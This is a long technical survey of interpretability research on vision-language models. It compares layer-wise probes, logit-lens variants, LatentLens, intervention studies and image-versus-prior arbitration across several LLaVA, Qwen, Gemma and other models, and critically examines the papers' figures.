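Suppose a photograph of a beagle scores 3.0 for "beagle" and 2.0 for "poodle". If rewording the question adds $w_b \cdot d$ to each score, and this is 0 for beagles and 1.5 for poodles, the probe predicts "poodle", by 3.5 to 3.0. Lowering the constant $c_b$ for poodles by 1.5 would restore every original prediction. Accuracy can therefore drop sharply without any loss of information about the breed.

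The real shift probably varies between photographs, and some information may be lost. Yu and Lee's fixed probes can't distinguish these cases, but a new probe trained on the reworded questions could. Fixed probes can be fragile. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), fixed probes of random text networks reached 20.6% to 28.9% accuracy on new numbered text, but only 11.1% to 12.2% when the researchers removed the numbering. The researchers warn that such a failure does not show that the information is missing. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that even a newly trained linear probe can miss information stored in a nonlinear form.

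Testing probes under changed conditions is still useful. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) recommends it because high accuracy under one condition is weak evidence of how a model organises its states. Yu and Lee's curves are good evidence that the organisation at the last position changes with depth, but the names they give the stages are disputed.

The name "visual grounding" for layers 1 to 4 has the least support. The evidence is that accuracy rises slightly in the first two layers and that rewording the question has little effect. But a probe that performs poorly has little accuracy to lose. A single changed word may also have hardly affected the last position by then, because attention has had only a few layers to carry information there.

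*Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (Palacios, Basile and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for doubt. The researchers kept the image out of the first six layers of LLaVA-7B and two other models, and average performance stayed above 90% of normal. This is hard to reconcile with the knockout experiment in LLaVA-1.5-13B, where blocking the earliest layers lowered the answer's probability by about 60%, although a lower probability doesn't necessarily change the answer.

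The later stages have better support. Palacios and colleagues also read the state at the last position, using multiple-choice questions about an image's class. They shuffled the answer letters, so "dog" might be A in one question and B in the next. For each state, they measured the share of its nearest neighbours that had the same class. In LLaVA-7B this share peaked at 0.9 at layer 12, then fell below 0.4 as the states regrouped by answer letter. On four other benchmarks, a classifier fitted at each layer matched the full model's accuracy from around layer 14, while the logit lens improved only later. So the late layers seem to convert an available answer into the required letter, which agrees with Yu and Lee's last stage. The classifiers predicted answers, so they don't show whether the class can still be read after the states regroup.

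The late layers still hold information about the image, even if their role is "formatting the answer". In Yu and Lee's own results, the breed is as readable late in the model with a reworded question as with the original. Sheta and colleagues probed the middle and last layers of eight models for properties such as colour, material, number and shape, with random labels as a control. Qwen2-VL, MiniCPM-o and InternVL did well on the harder properties, especially at the last layer, but LLaVA-1.5-7B barely beat the control.

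All of Yu and Lee's curves also describe a single position. The patches may already contain everything needed to identify the breed at layer 3, even though the score at that position is low. The recovery after layer 13 is also ambiguous, because attention could have brought the breed information in again from other positions. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) avoids this limitation by training separate probes for the vision encoder, the image positions and the question positions.

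### Splitting the information by where it is held

Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, looked at the image and question positions of LLaVA-1.5-7B. At each layer they averaged the image-position states into one vector, $X_V$, and the question-position states into another, $X_L$. They then estimated how much the two vectors reveal about a target $Y$, which their appendix defines as the model's score for the correct answer. A method called partial information decomposition splits this amount into four parts:

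$$I(X_V, X_L; Y) = R + U_V + U_L + S$$

The redundant part, $R$, is the information available from either vector alone. $U_V$ is available only from the image vector, and $U_L$ only from the question vector. The synergy, $S$, is available only from both together. In the earlier example of whether a shirt and a car have the same colour, all the information would be synergy if each vector recorded one of the colours and all four combinations were equally likely.

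Across six kinds of GQA question, $U_V$ peaked at layer 0 or 1 and then declined. $U_L$ usually dipped around layer 13 and rose sharply from about layer 19. At the last layer, $U_L$ made up 82% of the total on average, compared with 6% for $U_V$. The curves had almost the same shape in LLaVA-1.6-7B, where the late rise started at about layer 18. The researchers conclude that the model translates visual evidence into its language states early and does most of its later processing in those states.

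$U_L$ is measured at the question positions, which have already drawn information from the image, so "language" here describes only where the information is. The 82% therefore doesn't measure how much of the answer comes from the language prior. The fall in $U_V$ is also weak evidence that the patches lose detail, because averaging over all 576 patches nearly hides a small object.

The numbers have problems of their own. The abstract puts synergy below 2%, but the final-layer figures for LLaVA-1.5 average 1.28 of 22.28 bits, or about 6%. The stated formula for redundancy is

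$$R = \min\{I(X_L;Y),\ I(X_V;Y)\}$$

and each unique part is what remains after subtracting $R$ from that vector's information. One of the two must then be zero, yet the results list positive values for both in five of the six tasks. Perhaps the figures average several estimates. Wu and colleagues themselves advise caution about the absolute values and place more trust in the trends.

They also blocked attention from the question to the image at every layer of LLaVA-1.6. If $U_L$ consisted mainly of visual information that had moved into the question, this should have lowered it. For questions about relations, $U_L$ instead rose from 21.5 to 23.1 bits. The researchers call this compensation by the later layers, but it could equally mean that $U_L$ measures something other than transferred visual evidence. Until someone determines which explanation is right, the curves add little to what knockout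 experiments had already established about the early transfer.

### Swapping images to test one skill at a time

Dog breeds test only one visual skill, so the next study is broader: Shi, Yu and Yang (2025), in *Vision Function Layer in Multimodal LLMs*, tested four by intervening in the model. As a model generates an answer, each new position attends at every layer to stored information about the image patches. Shi and colleagues replaced this information at one layer only with that of a second image and checked whether the answer changed. They designed each pair of images to differ in one respect. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has 28 layers.

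| Skill | Image pair | What counted as a change | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising an object | A photograph containing it and a blank image | The answer "No" | 0–10, with some effect later |
| Counting | Scenes with different numbers of objects | A different number | 12 (87.4% changed) |
| Locating an object | The same object in different places | A box that fits the second image | 18 (100%) |
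| Reading text | Different words on a blank background | Different text | 22 (92.8%) |

The test for locating objects is the most convincing, because the model had to output the position from the second image. In the counting and reading tests, a garbled answer would also have qualified as a change. The exact layers are uncertain here too, since the paper's introduction places counting in layers 14 to 16.

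Shi and colleagues removed the visual tokens from the model's last layers and measured accuracy on ordinary benchmarks, where such pairs are hard to construct.

| Model | Visual tokens removed from | Object present? (POPE) | Spatial questions (CV-Bench) | Text in images (TextVQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | No layers | 86.4 | 56.2 | 47.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Last 8 of 32 | 86.4 | 56.4 | 44.8 |
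| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Last 16 | 86.0 | 53.7 | 18.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Last 20 | 83.2 | 43.0 | 13.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | No layers | 86.1 | 80.8 | 82.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Last 4 of 28 | 86.3 | 81.0 | 74.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Last 8 | 86.2 | 80.6 | 15.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Last 12 | 79.5 | 69.1 | 13.8 |

In both models, reading text suffers first, then answering spatial questions, then recognising objects. This limits Yu and Lee's account of the late layers, in which LLaVA-1.5 is formatting its answer from layer 16. Without visual tokens in layers 17 to 32, the model's score for reading text falls by more than half. Those layers may do little besides formatting when the model answers a yes/no question about an animal, but it still needs the image there to read a street sign.

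Shi and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on spatial questions, adjusting only the 12 layers where the counting swap had any effect. The model averaged 85.0 on CV-Bench, compared with 84.4 when they adjusted all layers and 82.7 when they adjusted only the others. The selected layers seem to matter for these tasks, though the advantage over adjusting all layers is small.

### Adding a concept to the states

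Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, compared kinds of visual content. For a concept such as "cat", they took 100 pairs of images with and without it and averaged the difference between their last-position states at layer $\ell$:

$$v^{\ell} = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\left(h^{\ell}(x_i^{+}) - h^{\ell}(x_i^{-})\right)$$

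They then added $v^{\ell}$ to the states for another image and checked whether the concept appeared in the model's description. For each example, they recorded the layer where adding the vector brought the description closest to the concept. In Gemma 3 4B, the best layers for physical objects clustered around layers 19 and 33 of 34. The best layers for emotions were most often in the middle, and those for abstract concepts such as justice were most often near the end, while those for visual styles were spread throughout. The 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 had a similar distribution, but models from other families did not.

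This tests whether adding a vector is enough to produce a concept, but it doesn't identify the layer where the model normally computes that concept. Near the end of the model, adding a vector can raise a word's score almost directly. In Gemma 3 4B, the average peak effect for objects multiplied the target word's unnormalised probability by $5.2 \times 10^{21}$, equivalent to adding 50 to its score.

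Deng and colleagues conclude that objects are localised in a few layers and abstract concepts are distributed across many, but this depends on the measure. Their index is near 0 when an effect is concentrated in a few layers and 1 when it is even across all of them. The index averaged 0.07 for objects and 0.43 for abstract concepts when it was based on how often the concept appeared in the output. When it was based on the change in the word's score, the averages were 0.93 and 0.94, so both were spread almost evenly. The researchers also used different prompts, asking for a concise description when extracting objects and for the image's "deep meaning" when extracting abstract concepts, which may account for some of the contrast.

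### Reusing a layer on another model

Raghu and Pandev (2026), in *Don't Blink*, needed to choose layers in order to track how much a model attends to the relevant part of an image during long reasoning. They used 100 images with boxes around the evidence for the answer. For each layer, they calculated how well attention separates patches inside the box from those outside:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{s=1}^{100}\mathrm{AUROC}\left(y^{(s)}, \bar{a}^{(\ell,s)}\right)$$

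Here $y^{(s)}$ marks the patches inside the box for image $s$, and $\bar{a}^{(\ell,s)}$ is the attention to each patch, averaged over heads. AUROC is the area under the ROC curve, and a value of 0.5 is again chance level. They then selected six neighbouring layers around the peak.

The values peaked at about 0.75 to 0.77 in layers 0 to 5 of the 2- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL models. In GLM-4.6V-Flash, they peaked in layers 15 to 20 of 40, so using Qwen's layers on GLM would have missed the peak. Raghu and Pandev connect the difference to how images enter each model, since Qwen3-VL feeds image features into several layers. They also acknowledge that attention is only correlational evidence, so the models may not use the image in these layers.

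Another measure points to a very different layer in the same model family. *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained probes to identify which of seven types of task Qwen3-VL-8B was given. Accuracy stayed below 40% up to layer 11 and peaked at 99.37% at layer 21 of 36. These probes used pooled states and may have relied partly on the wording of the task, whereas Raghu and Pandev measured attention to a region. Both results can be correct, so any claim about "the visual layer of Qwen3-VL" needs to specify what the layer is for.

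Results for models from the same family usually agree when the measurement stays the same, as they did for Yu and Lee's two LLaVA models and Deng and colleagues' two Gemma models. There are exceptions, such as the different layers used earlier for the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL. Converting layer numbers into shares of total depth doesn't make the stages line up between families. By Yu and Lee's boundaries, layer 18 of LLaVA-1.5, at 56% depth, is in the formatting stage, while the same depth in Qwen2-VL, about layer 16, is in the middle of the reasoning stage.

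A fixed depth can still work reasonably well if one only needs features for a classifier. In the text models Odonnat and colleagues tested, a fixed choice at 60% depth recovered 86% of the average gain from searching every layer and component, but in vision models a fixed choice recovered only 42%. For vision-language models, it is safer to repeat the search for each model and task. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026), which probes six such models, treats a peak picked from a curve of accuracy by layer as exploratory. Choosing the layer on one part of the data and testing it on another keeps a chance peak from inflating the layer's measured accuracy.

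Palacios and colleagues show that choosing layers separately for each model can help. They fine-tuned only layers 6 to 16 of LLaVA-7B and kept 98.9% of the performance of full fine-tuning, compared with 93.7% when they trained only the remaining layers. For LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B, they selected layers 8 to 25 and kept 100.4%, compared with 98.0% for the remaining layers. A layer chosen for one model is therefore a reasonable first guess for another in the same family, for the same task and position, but it needs to be tested again in a different family.

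## Comparing image patches with words in context

Most evidence about what individual patches represent comes from the logit lens, which suggests that patches become readable in late layers. In LLaVA-1.5, the lens worked best at about 80% depth. But when it produces nonsense at layer 5, either the patch has no clear meaning there or the lens can't decode that layer's format. *LatentLens* helps distinguish these cases by comparing patches with the hidden states of words in real sentences.

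### Why the logit lens misreads patches

A lens of this kind has a set of candidate descriptions, each with a reference vector $r_j$. It scores a hidden state against every reference vector and returns the descriptions with the highest scores:

$$s_j = f(h_i^{\ell},\, r_j)$$

For the logit lens, the candidates are the tokens in the vocabulary, the reference vectors are the rows of the unembedding matrix $E$, and $f$ is the dot product. A simpler variant, EmbeddingLens, uses the model's input token embeddings as the reference vectors and cosine similarity as $f$.

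Each method uses the same reference vectors at every layer, although the format of the hidden states changes with depth. A patch at layer 5 could closely resemble the model's representation of "tower" at that layer and still have a low dot product with the row for "tower" in $E$, because that row only has to match states after the last layer.

The candidates are also limited to tokens, and many words have no token of their own. A tokenizer may split "belfry" into "b", "elf" and "ry", none of which describes a bell tower.

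The model also uses the rows of $E$ to predict the next word, which can differ from the word that describes the current position. In the researchers' example, the logit lens returned "potato" for a patch containing the printed word "couch", presumably because it continued the phrase as "couch potato". LatentLens returned "couch" for the same patch.

### Searching millions of captions

LatentLens needs no training. It works as follows:

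1. Run 2.99 million short captions from Visual Genome, a collection of described photographs, through the language model.
2. Save the hidden states of the words at eight layers: 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 24 and two near the end. To limit memory, keep at most 20 examples of each token per layer.
3. Run the model on an image and take the hidden state of a patch at any layer.
4. Find the five saved states with the highest cosine similarity to the patch, whichever layer they came from.
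5. Return the matching words with their captions, joining word pieces where necessary.

If $r_{j,t}^{m}$ is the state of token $t$ in caption $j$ after layer $m$, the best match for patch $i$ at layer $\ell$ is

$$(j^*, t^*, m^*) = \arg\max_{j,t,m}\ \cos\left(h_i^{\ell},\ r_{j,t}^{m}\right)$$

Because of the causal mask, a saved state depends only on its own word and the words before it. In the caption "large stone tower with gold clocks", the state of "clocks" can reflect the stone tower and the gold, but the state of "tower" can't reflect the clocks. The researchers checked 50 successful matches by hand. In 64% of them, the preceding words improved the description, and in 8% they were misleading.

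Building the collection takes about 13 hours and 26 GB for each language model, and searching it takes about 29 milliseconds per image. In a test on three models, a random 1% of the saved states worked nearly as well as all of them, with 67.3% of patches readable instead of 71.6%.

ContextualLens also compares patches with words in context, but only with words from the model's own answer. LatentLens isn't limited to those words, so it can describe a patch whose content the answer doesn't mention.

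### How many patches are readable

The researchers built nine models by combining three language models (OLMo-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama 3 8B) with three vision encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2). They trained only the connector, using detailed image captions. DINOv2 is informative because it learned from images alone. The researchers also tested six public models.

For each model, the researchers sampled 100 patches from 100 images. They gave GPT-5 the image, with a box around the patch and its eight neighbours, and the five words that a lens had returned. A patch counted as readable if GPT-5 judged at least one of the words to be related to it. The researchers also labelled 1,020 cases themselves, and their labels matched GPT-5's in 84.4% of them. Cohen's kappa was 0.68, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

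LatentLens made an average of 68% of patches readable across all 15 models and all layers tested, compared with 32% for EmbeddingLens and 24% for the logit lens.

The 68% depends on a generous definition of "readable". A patch passes if even one word in five fits, and that word may name something visible in the patch, a related idea or something elsewhere in the picture. Of the words GPT-5 accepted, 65% named something visible in the patch. When the researchers trained a model only to answer whether an object was at the top or the bottom of an image, about 38% of its patches still passed, mostly because of a few generic words such as "upper" and "background". The comparison between lenses is more reliable than the percentages, because GPT-5 judged all three.

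The choice of lens also changes how readability appears to develop with depth. In the nine controlled models, fewer than 25% of patches were readable with the logit lens in the early layers, though in the OLMo models the share reached 60% to 80% at layers 24 and 30 of 32. With LatentLens, the share was between 60% and 85% at almost every layer, including the input, and its lowest value was about 53%, at the last layer of some OLMo models.

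LatentLens finds words related to a patch from the start of OLMo's layers, while logit lens results rise only in the second half. The late rise therefore probably marks the point where patch states begin to resemble rows of $E$. The same may be true of the late peak in LLaVA-1.5, since LatentLens could read more than half of that model's patches on average across its layers. The logit lens can still show where a patch is in a format close to the output, but it is poor evidence of when the patch's meaning first appears.

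The tuned lens learns a separate correction for each layer, so it might solve the format problem. The researchers trained it on about 1.15 million visual tokens from 2,000 images and tested it on four of their models. The table shows the percentage of readable patches, averaged over layers.

| Language model and encoder | Logit lens | Tuned lens | LatentLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B with SigLIP | 7.1 | 8.9 | 62.3 |
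| Llama 3 8B with DINOv2 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 77.4 |
| Qwen2-7B with SigLIP | 10.8 | 7.4 | 74.3 |
| OLMo-7B with CLIP | 34.3 | 25.2 | 72.3 |

The tuned lens did worse than the plain logit lens on three of the four. A likely reason is that it is trained to match the model's final output. The model never uses that output at image positions, so matching it more closely doesn't necessarily describe the patch better.

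The share of readable patches varied much more across the public models than across the controlled ones. With LatentLens, 86% of patches were readable in Molmo-7B-D and 78% in Molmo-72B, but only 55% to 62% in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B. In two larger models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B, the share fell to between 33% and 35%, so the claim that most patches are readable doesn't hold for them, though LatentLens still did better than the other lenses. Size alone can't explain the drop, since Molmo-72B is larger than either model, and the researchers leave the cause open.

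### Input patches resemble words from the middle layers

LatentLens compares each patch with words from several layers, so it also shows which stage of text processing the patch most resembles. Patches at the input (layer 0) were usually closest to words from the middle layers. In OLMo with SigLIP, most of the best matches came from layer 8. In Qwen2 with SigLIP, patches at every depth were closest to words from layer 16. The researchers call this the Mid-Layer Leap and also found it in all six public models, though in Qwen2-VL-7B the leap was only to layer 4. The layer numbers are approximate because the collection has no states between layers 4 and 8 or between 8 and 16.

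The probable explanation is that a patch already has context from the vision encoder when it enters the language model. At layer 0, a word is only a stored vector, the same in every sentence, and the language model needs several layers to add its context.

In the controlled models, the states of image patches change slowly across layers. The cosine similarity between a patch's state and its input often stayed above 0.8 through the middle layers, whereas for words it often fell below 0.4 by layer 4. This fits the finding by Palacios and colleagues that LLaVA-7B keeps over 90% of its performance when the first six layers don't process the image.

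The flat readability curves are also less surprising if the state at layer 10 is nearly the same as the input, because reading both then gives almost the same result. In Qwen2-VL, whose language model was also trained on images, the similarity fell from 0.96 to 0.10 over the layers, so its patches may not keep the same meaning throughout.

### Readable patches and the model's behaviour

The main gap in *LatentLens* is that it doesn't test whether the readings affect a model's output. The researchers tried removing 30% of the visual tokens, either readable or unreadable ones, to see which mattered more for captions. They didn't report the results because some models behaved so strangely. In response to a reviewer's question, they said they didn't know whether the readings influenced the model.

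The paper's data suggest that a patch can be readable, in that it resembles a sensible word, without giving the model what it needs to write a good caption. Llama 3 had more readable patches with DINOv2 than with SigLIP (77.4% against 62.3%), but its captions were much worse with DINOv2, scoring 4.5 out of 10 against 7.0 with SigLIP.

Individual words also deserve some caution. When the researchers retrained a connector from a different random start, the share of readable patches hardly changed, but on average only 2.5 of the five best words stayed the same, though most of the replacements were closely related to the originals. Visual Genome describes everyday photographs, so the method will probably work less well on other images, such as medical scans. Nouns made up almost half of the matches, partly because the captions mostly name objects.

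### Removing what patches have in common

Instead of changing the reference vectors, one can correct the patch before applying the logit lens. *When Language Overwrites Vision* starts from the idea that visual training makes patches too similar to text. The researchers computed the average vector $m$ of words in captions and the directions $k_1, k_2, \dots$ in which those vectors vary most. The leading directions were nearly the same for different text collections, so they seem to reflect language in general and not any particular subject. The correction removes the first $K$ of them from a patch state $v$:

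$$v' = v - \sum_{i=1}^{K}\big((v-m)\cdot k_i\big)\,k_i$$

This correction turned commas and articles into words such as "bench" and "refrigerator" at layers 26 to 28. The published examples cover eleven patches from four images, with no figure for how often the correction works.

The researchers also trained linear probes to detect 80 kinds of object. The probes did better at every layer after the correction, which the researchers take as evidence that the text directions had masked visual detail. But the correction can't have made any new information available to a linear probe. If $P$ is the matrix that removes the directions, then apart from a constant

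$$w\cdot v' = w\cdot(Pv) = (Pw)\cdot v$$

so any linear probe of the corrected state has an exact equivalent on the original. The improvement must come from the fitting. These probes had limited data and a penalty on large weights, and removing large irrelevant values makes such a probe easier to train.

There is better evidence that the directions affect the models' output. Removing them during captioning lowered the share of captions with an invented object from 35.2% to 29.8% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and from 52.8% to 45.6% in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Qwen's captions mentioned about as many real objects as before, but LLaVA's mentioned slightly fewer (75.1% of them, down from 77.9%), so part of LLaVA's improvement may come from captions that mention less.

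### Fitting a lens to the later layers

Huang and Wang (2026) encountered a similar problem in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*. When they averaged a photograph's patch states and decoded the result, words such as "photo" and "image" ranked near the top for almost every picture. They fixed this by subtracting $\mu_{\ell}$, the average state over a set of ordinary photographs.

Their method, MC-Lens, also accounts for the layers between a state and the output. It builds on the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced for text models earlier in 2026. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Here it records how much a small change in each entry of an intermediate state would change each entry of the final state. Huang and Wang averaged these matrices over many images and questions to get one matrix $J_{\ell}$ per layer, and then computed

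$$\mathrm{lens}_{\ell}(h) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(E\,\mathrm{Norm}[J_{\ell}(h-\mu_{\ell})]\big)$$

If $J_{\ell}$ is the identity matrix and $\mu_{\ell}$ is zero, this is the logit lens.

The tuned lens also uses a fitted matrix, but to predict the final output at the patch itself. For MC-Lens, Huang and Wang counted only the patch's effects on text positions, because the model produces no output at image positions. MC-Lens therefore estimates which words a patch state would make more likely in the text, which is closer to what people usually want to know.

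They tested it in Qwen3-VL-8B on 128 photographs of 32 objects, without asking the model a question. The object's name became easier to read towards the end of the vision encoder, harder in the first layers of the language model, and then easier in later layers than it had been in the encoder. In most of the nine models they compared, the name also became easier to read in the later layers, but in one version of DeepSeek-VL2 it stayed hard to read throughout.

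So depth matters again, whereas the LatentLens curves were flat. But the tests differ, since LatentLens counts any related word for a single patch as a match, while Huang and Wang looked for the object's name in the average of all patches. A patch might also resemble a word in early layers but only later be in a form that raises the word's probability. The weak results in early layers could also be another fault of the tool, since an averaged matrix is probably a worse approximation when more layers remain.

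Another of their results raises a question about cosine similarity, which LatentLens relies on. In a small model they trained, they compared average image states with average text states at the same layer. Cosine similarity was close to chance at predicting whether an image showed the object named in the text. LatentLens compares single patches and can match words from other layers, which may be why cosine similarity works better there.

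Huang and Wang then tested whether editing a concept changes the answer. They showed the model a Canadian flag, asked for the country's capital, and replaced the part of the model's internal state related to Canada with the part related to Australia. The answer changed from "Ottawa" to "Canberra". Fewer than half of such edits worked when they used the directions for about eight forms of each country's name, including spellings and translations, but nearly all worked when they used five directions that together best reconstructed the state. For the Canadian flag, "maple" was among the most important directions in a larger set, although it ranked only 116th in the lens's list of words. A list of top words can therefore leave out much of what the model represents about a concept.

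In a run with a plain grey image, restoring the country's part of the model's internal state along 35 directions recovered about 85% of the correct capitals. But that part was both sufficient and necessary for the correct answer in only 15% of cases, so the original answers rarely depended on these directions alone.

### Having the model draw a hidden state

In *The Elephant in the Question*, Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro (2026) study models that can both answer questions and generate images. Their method, V-Lens, turns the hidden state of a word in a question, rather than that of an image patch, into a picture. It puts the hidden state in place of the word "thing" in the request "a photo of a thing", and the model's own image generator draws the result.

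The state has to be adjusted first because it may come from a different layer than the one where it enters the request. With $x = h - \mu_{\ell}$, the inserted state is

$$v = \mu_R + s_R\,\frac{Dx}{\lVert Dx\rVert}, \qquad D = \mathrm{diag}\left(\frac{\sigma_R}{\sigma_{\ell}}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and spread of states at the original layer $\ell$ and the insertion layer $R$, and $s_R$ is the usual distance of a state from the average at layer $R$. All come from ordinary text, so the method needs no training on images.

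In one test, the models answered "Africa" to the question "On which continent does the biggest land animal live?" without mentioning an elephant, but the state at the word "animal" produced a picture of one. On up to 16 such questions per model, five models drew the unnamed object at least two thirds of the time when the state came from the insertion layer. The logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses ranked the object's name among the top ten words in at most four questions per model. But the success rate depends heavily on the questions. In a larger set covering three models, V-Lens recovered the object in only 33 of 104 cases.

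Just before the answer, the model Show-o2 drew the unnamed object in 11 of 15 cases from layer 24 of 28, but in none from layer 27. When a plain sentence named the object, its state produced the right picture in all 15 cases at both layers. The generator could therefore draw from layer 27, so something about how the model represented the unnamed object had changed by then. Braun and colleagues warn that a failed picture doesn't prove the information is gone, since it may remain in a form the generator can't draw.

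### Training the states to be readable

In *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026) keep the logit lens but change the model. They argue that patch representations can lose information about what the patches show during ordinary training, and that the lens therefore often fails on newer models such as Qwen2.5-VL.

Part of their argument concerns the layer before the last, the deepest one at which ordinary training reaches the patches at all. For patch $s$ at that layer, they derive the bound

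$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_s^{L-1}} \right\rVert \le C \sum_{j} A_{j,s}^{L} \left\lVert \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_j^{L}} \right\rVert$$

where $j$ runs over the positions that predict the answer, $A_{j,s}^{L}$ is the attention from position $j$ to the patch in the last layer, and $C$ is a constant. If the answer positions hardly attend to a patch there, training hardly affects its state at that depth.

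Their remedy, Logit Lens Loss, grades the patches directly. Let $p_s$ be the probability that the logit lens gives an object's name at patch $s$ after the last layer. With $B$ for the patches inside a box around the object and $\bar{B}$ for all the others, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LLL}} = -\,\underset{s\in B}{\mathrm{mean}}\,\log p_s \;-\; \underset{s\in \bar{B}}{\mathrm{mean}}\,\log(1-p_s)$$

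The first term rewards patches of a cat for decoding to "cat", and the second penalises other patches for doing so. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki fine-tuned two models on the usual loss plus half of this one.

| Test | LLaVA-1.5-7B: original | Usual loss | Both losses | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: original | Usual loss | Both losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of lens map with object (RefCOCO, %) | 59.4 | 61.2 | 67.8 | 63.2 | 65.1 | 71.2 |
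| Is the object present? (POPE, %) | 86.2 | 90.0 | 92.4 | 86.8 | 90.5 | 93.9 |
| Median error in pointing at an object (pixels) | 13.60 | 12.95 | 9.21 | 7.07 | 6.95 | 6.30 |
| General questions (GQA, %) | 62.0 | 61.9 | 62.1 | 60.4 | 60.5 | 60.7 |

The claim that the lens works worse on Qwen2.5-VL is based on a handful of example maps, and the table doesn't support it. Before any fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-VL's maps matched the objects better than LLaVA's (63.2% to 59.4%), and the same was true on two related datasets.

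The new loss makes the maps more accurate, which is expected because it trains the models on that property directly. The pointing test is more convincing because it used new images and new kinds of object, and the models answered in text. The POPE gains are harder to interpret because the models had been trained on about 160,000 questions of the same type. When trained only on the RefCOCO data, Qwen2.5-VL scored 87.9% on POPE, about one point above the original model.

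Esmaeilkhani and Latecki applied the loss to the last layer, whose patch states can't affect the answer. Any improvement in the answers must therefore come from the loss changing earlier layers or weights that text positions also use. Applying the loss to the last layer scored 93.9% on POPE, compared with 91.4% for layers 13 to 16.

Braun and colleagues tried a similar approach with pictures. They trained small additions to three models so that a pronoun's hidden state would produce a picture of what the pronoun referred to. In "A candle and a sandwich were on the table. He ate it", for instance, the state of "it" should produce a sandwich. On new pairs of texts, success rates rose from 2–11% to 86–94%. Before this training, the models often answered questions about the pronoun correctly even when V-Lens produced a picture of the wrong object, so a wrong picture did not necessarily mean that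 the model had misunderstood the sentence.

They also tested whether such training can change answers. Show-o2 read short stories and answered questions about the outcomes, such as whether white bread put in a toaster was now white or brown. Training on pictures of the correct outcome raised its accuracy from 36.3% to 49.6%, while training on pictures of the wrong outcome lowered it slightly, to 34.6%. In HunyuanImage-3.0, accuracy rose from 40.0% to 50.8% with the correct pictures, but also to 47.5% with the wrong ones, so most of that gain may not have come from what the pictures showed. Both models answered questions about the same stories they had trained on.

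## When a model sees a blue banana and answers yellow

A picture of a blue banana conflicts with the language prior that bananas are yellow, so the answer shows which one the model followed. If the model answers "yellow", either it failed to take in the colour (perceptual blindness), or it took in the colour and gave the usual answer anyway (arbitration failure). Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, argue that the cause is usually arbitration failure. They tested ten models with up to 72 billion parameters on edited images from an existing dataset, which contains 493 objects in an unusual colour and 727 examples in which the usual size difference between two objects is reversed.

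### Tracking both answers through the layers

For each image, they applied the logit lens at the last position of every layer and compared the score of the image answer, "blue", with that of the prior answer, "yellow". A model may favour "blue", "Blue" or a form with a space in front, so they used the best score among up to six forms of each word. If $z_t^{\ell}$ is the lens's score for token $t$ at layer $\ell$, the margin is

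$$m^{\ell} = \max_{t\in T_{\text{image}}} z_t^{\ell} \;-\; \max_{t\in T_{\text{prior}}} z_t^{\ell}$$

where the two sets $T$ contain the forms of each answer. The crossover layer is the first layer where the margin becomes positive and stays positive at the next. The table gives the averages for the colour images.

| Model | Crossover layer | Depth | Image answer ahead at the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
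| DeepSeek-Janus | 10.8 of 30 | 36% | 91% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 12.7 of 32 | 40% | 82% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 13.5 of 32 | 42% | 91% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 16.8 of 28 | 60% | 96% |
| BLIP-2 | 19.9 of 32 | 62% | 92% |
| InternVL2-8B | 21.2 of 32 | 66% | 58% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 19.8 of 28 | 71% | 75% |
| InternVL2-26B | 17.7 of 48 | 37% | 87% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 20.6 of 40 | 52% | 91% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 45.6 of 80 | 57% | 96% |

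In the invented blue banana example, "blue" led at a middle layer and "yellow" overtook it. The crossover marks the opposite change, where the image answer takes the lead, and for most images it stays ahead to the end. So the later layers often move the answer towards the image. The crossover depth alone doesn't show whether "blue" ever led in the cases that ended in "yellow".

Crossover depth is a poor guide to how often a model follows the image. LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL2-8B cross over at similar depths, yet the image answer finishes ahead in 96% of cases in LLaVA-OneVision and 58% in InternVL2-8B. The two models differ in the final margin, which matters because the output depends only on the scores at the last layer. In LLaVA-OneVision and BLIP-2, the image answer led by an average of 3.2 to 5.7, and even a lead of 3.2 makes "blue" about 25 times as probable as "yellow". In InternVL2-8B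 and LLaVA-NeXT, the average lead was only 0.6 to 1.0, so a small change could reverse the order. The larger InternVL2 and Qwen2-VL models crossed over earlier and followed the image more often, but the larger LLaVA-1.5 crossed over later and did no better.

The size results are less reliable. When the researchers changed "Which is bigger?" to "Which is smaller?", agreement was only 48% to 54%, which suggests that the models were partly reacting to keywords.

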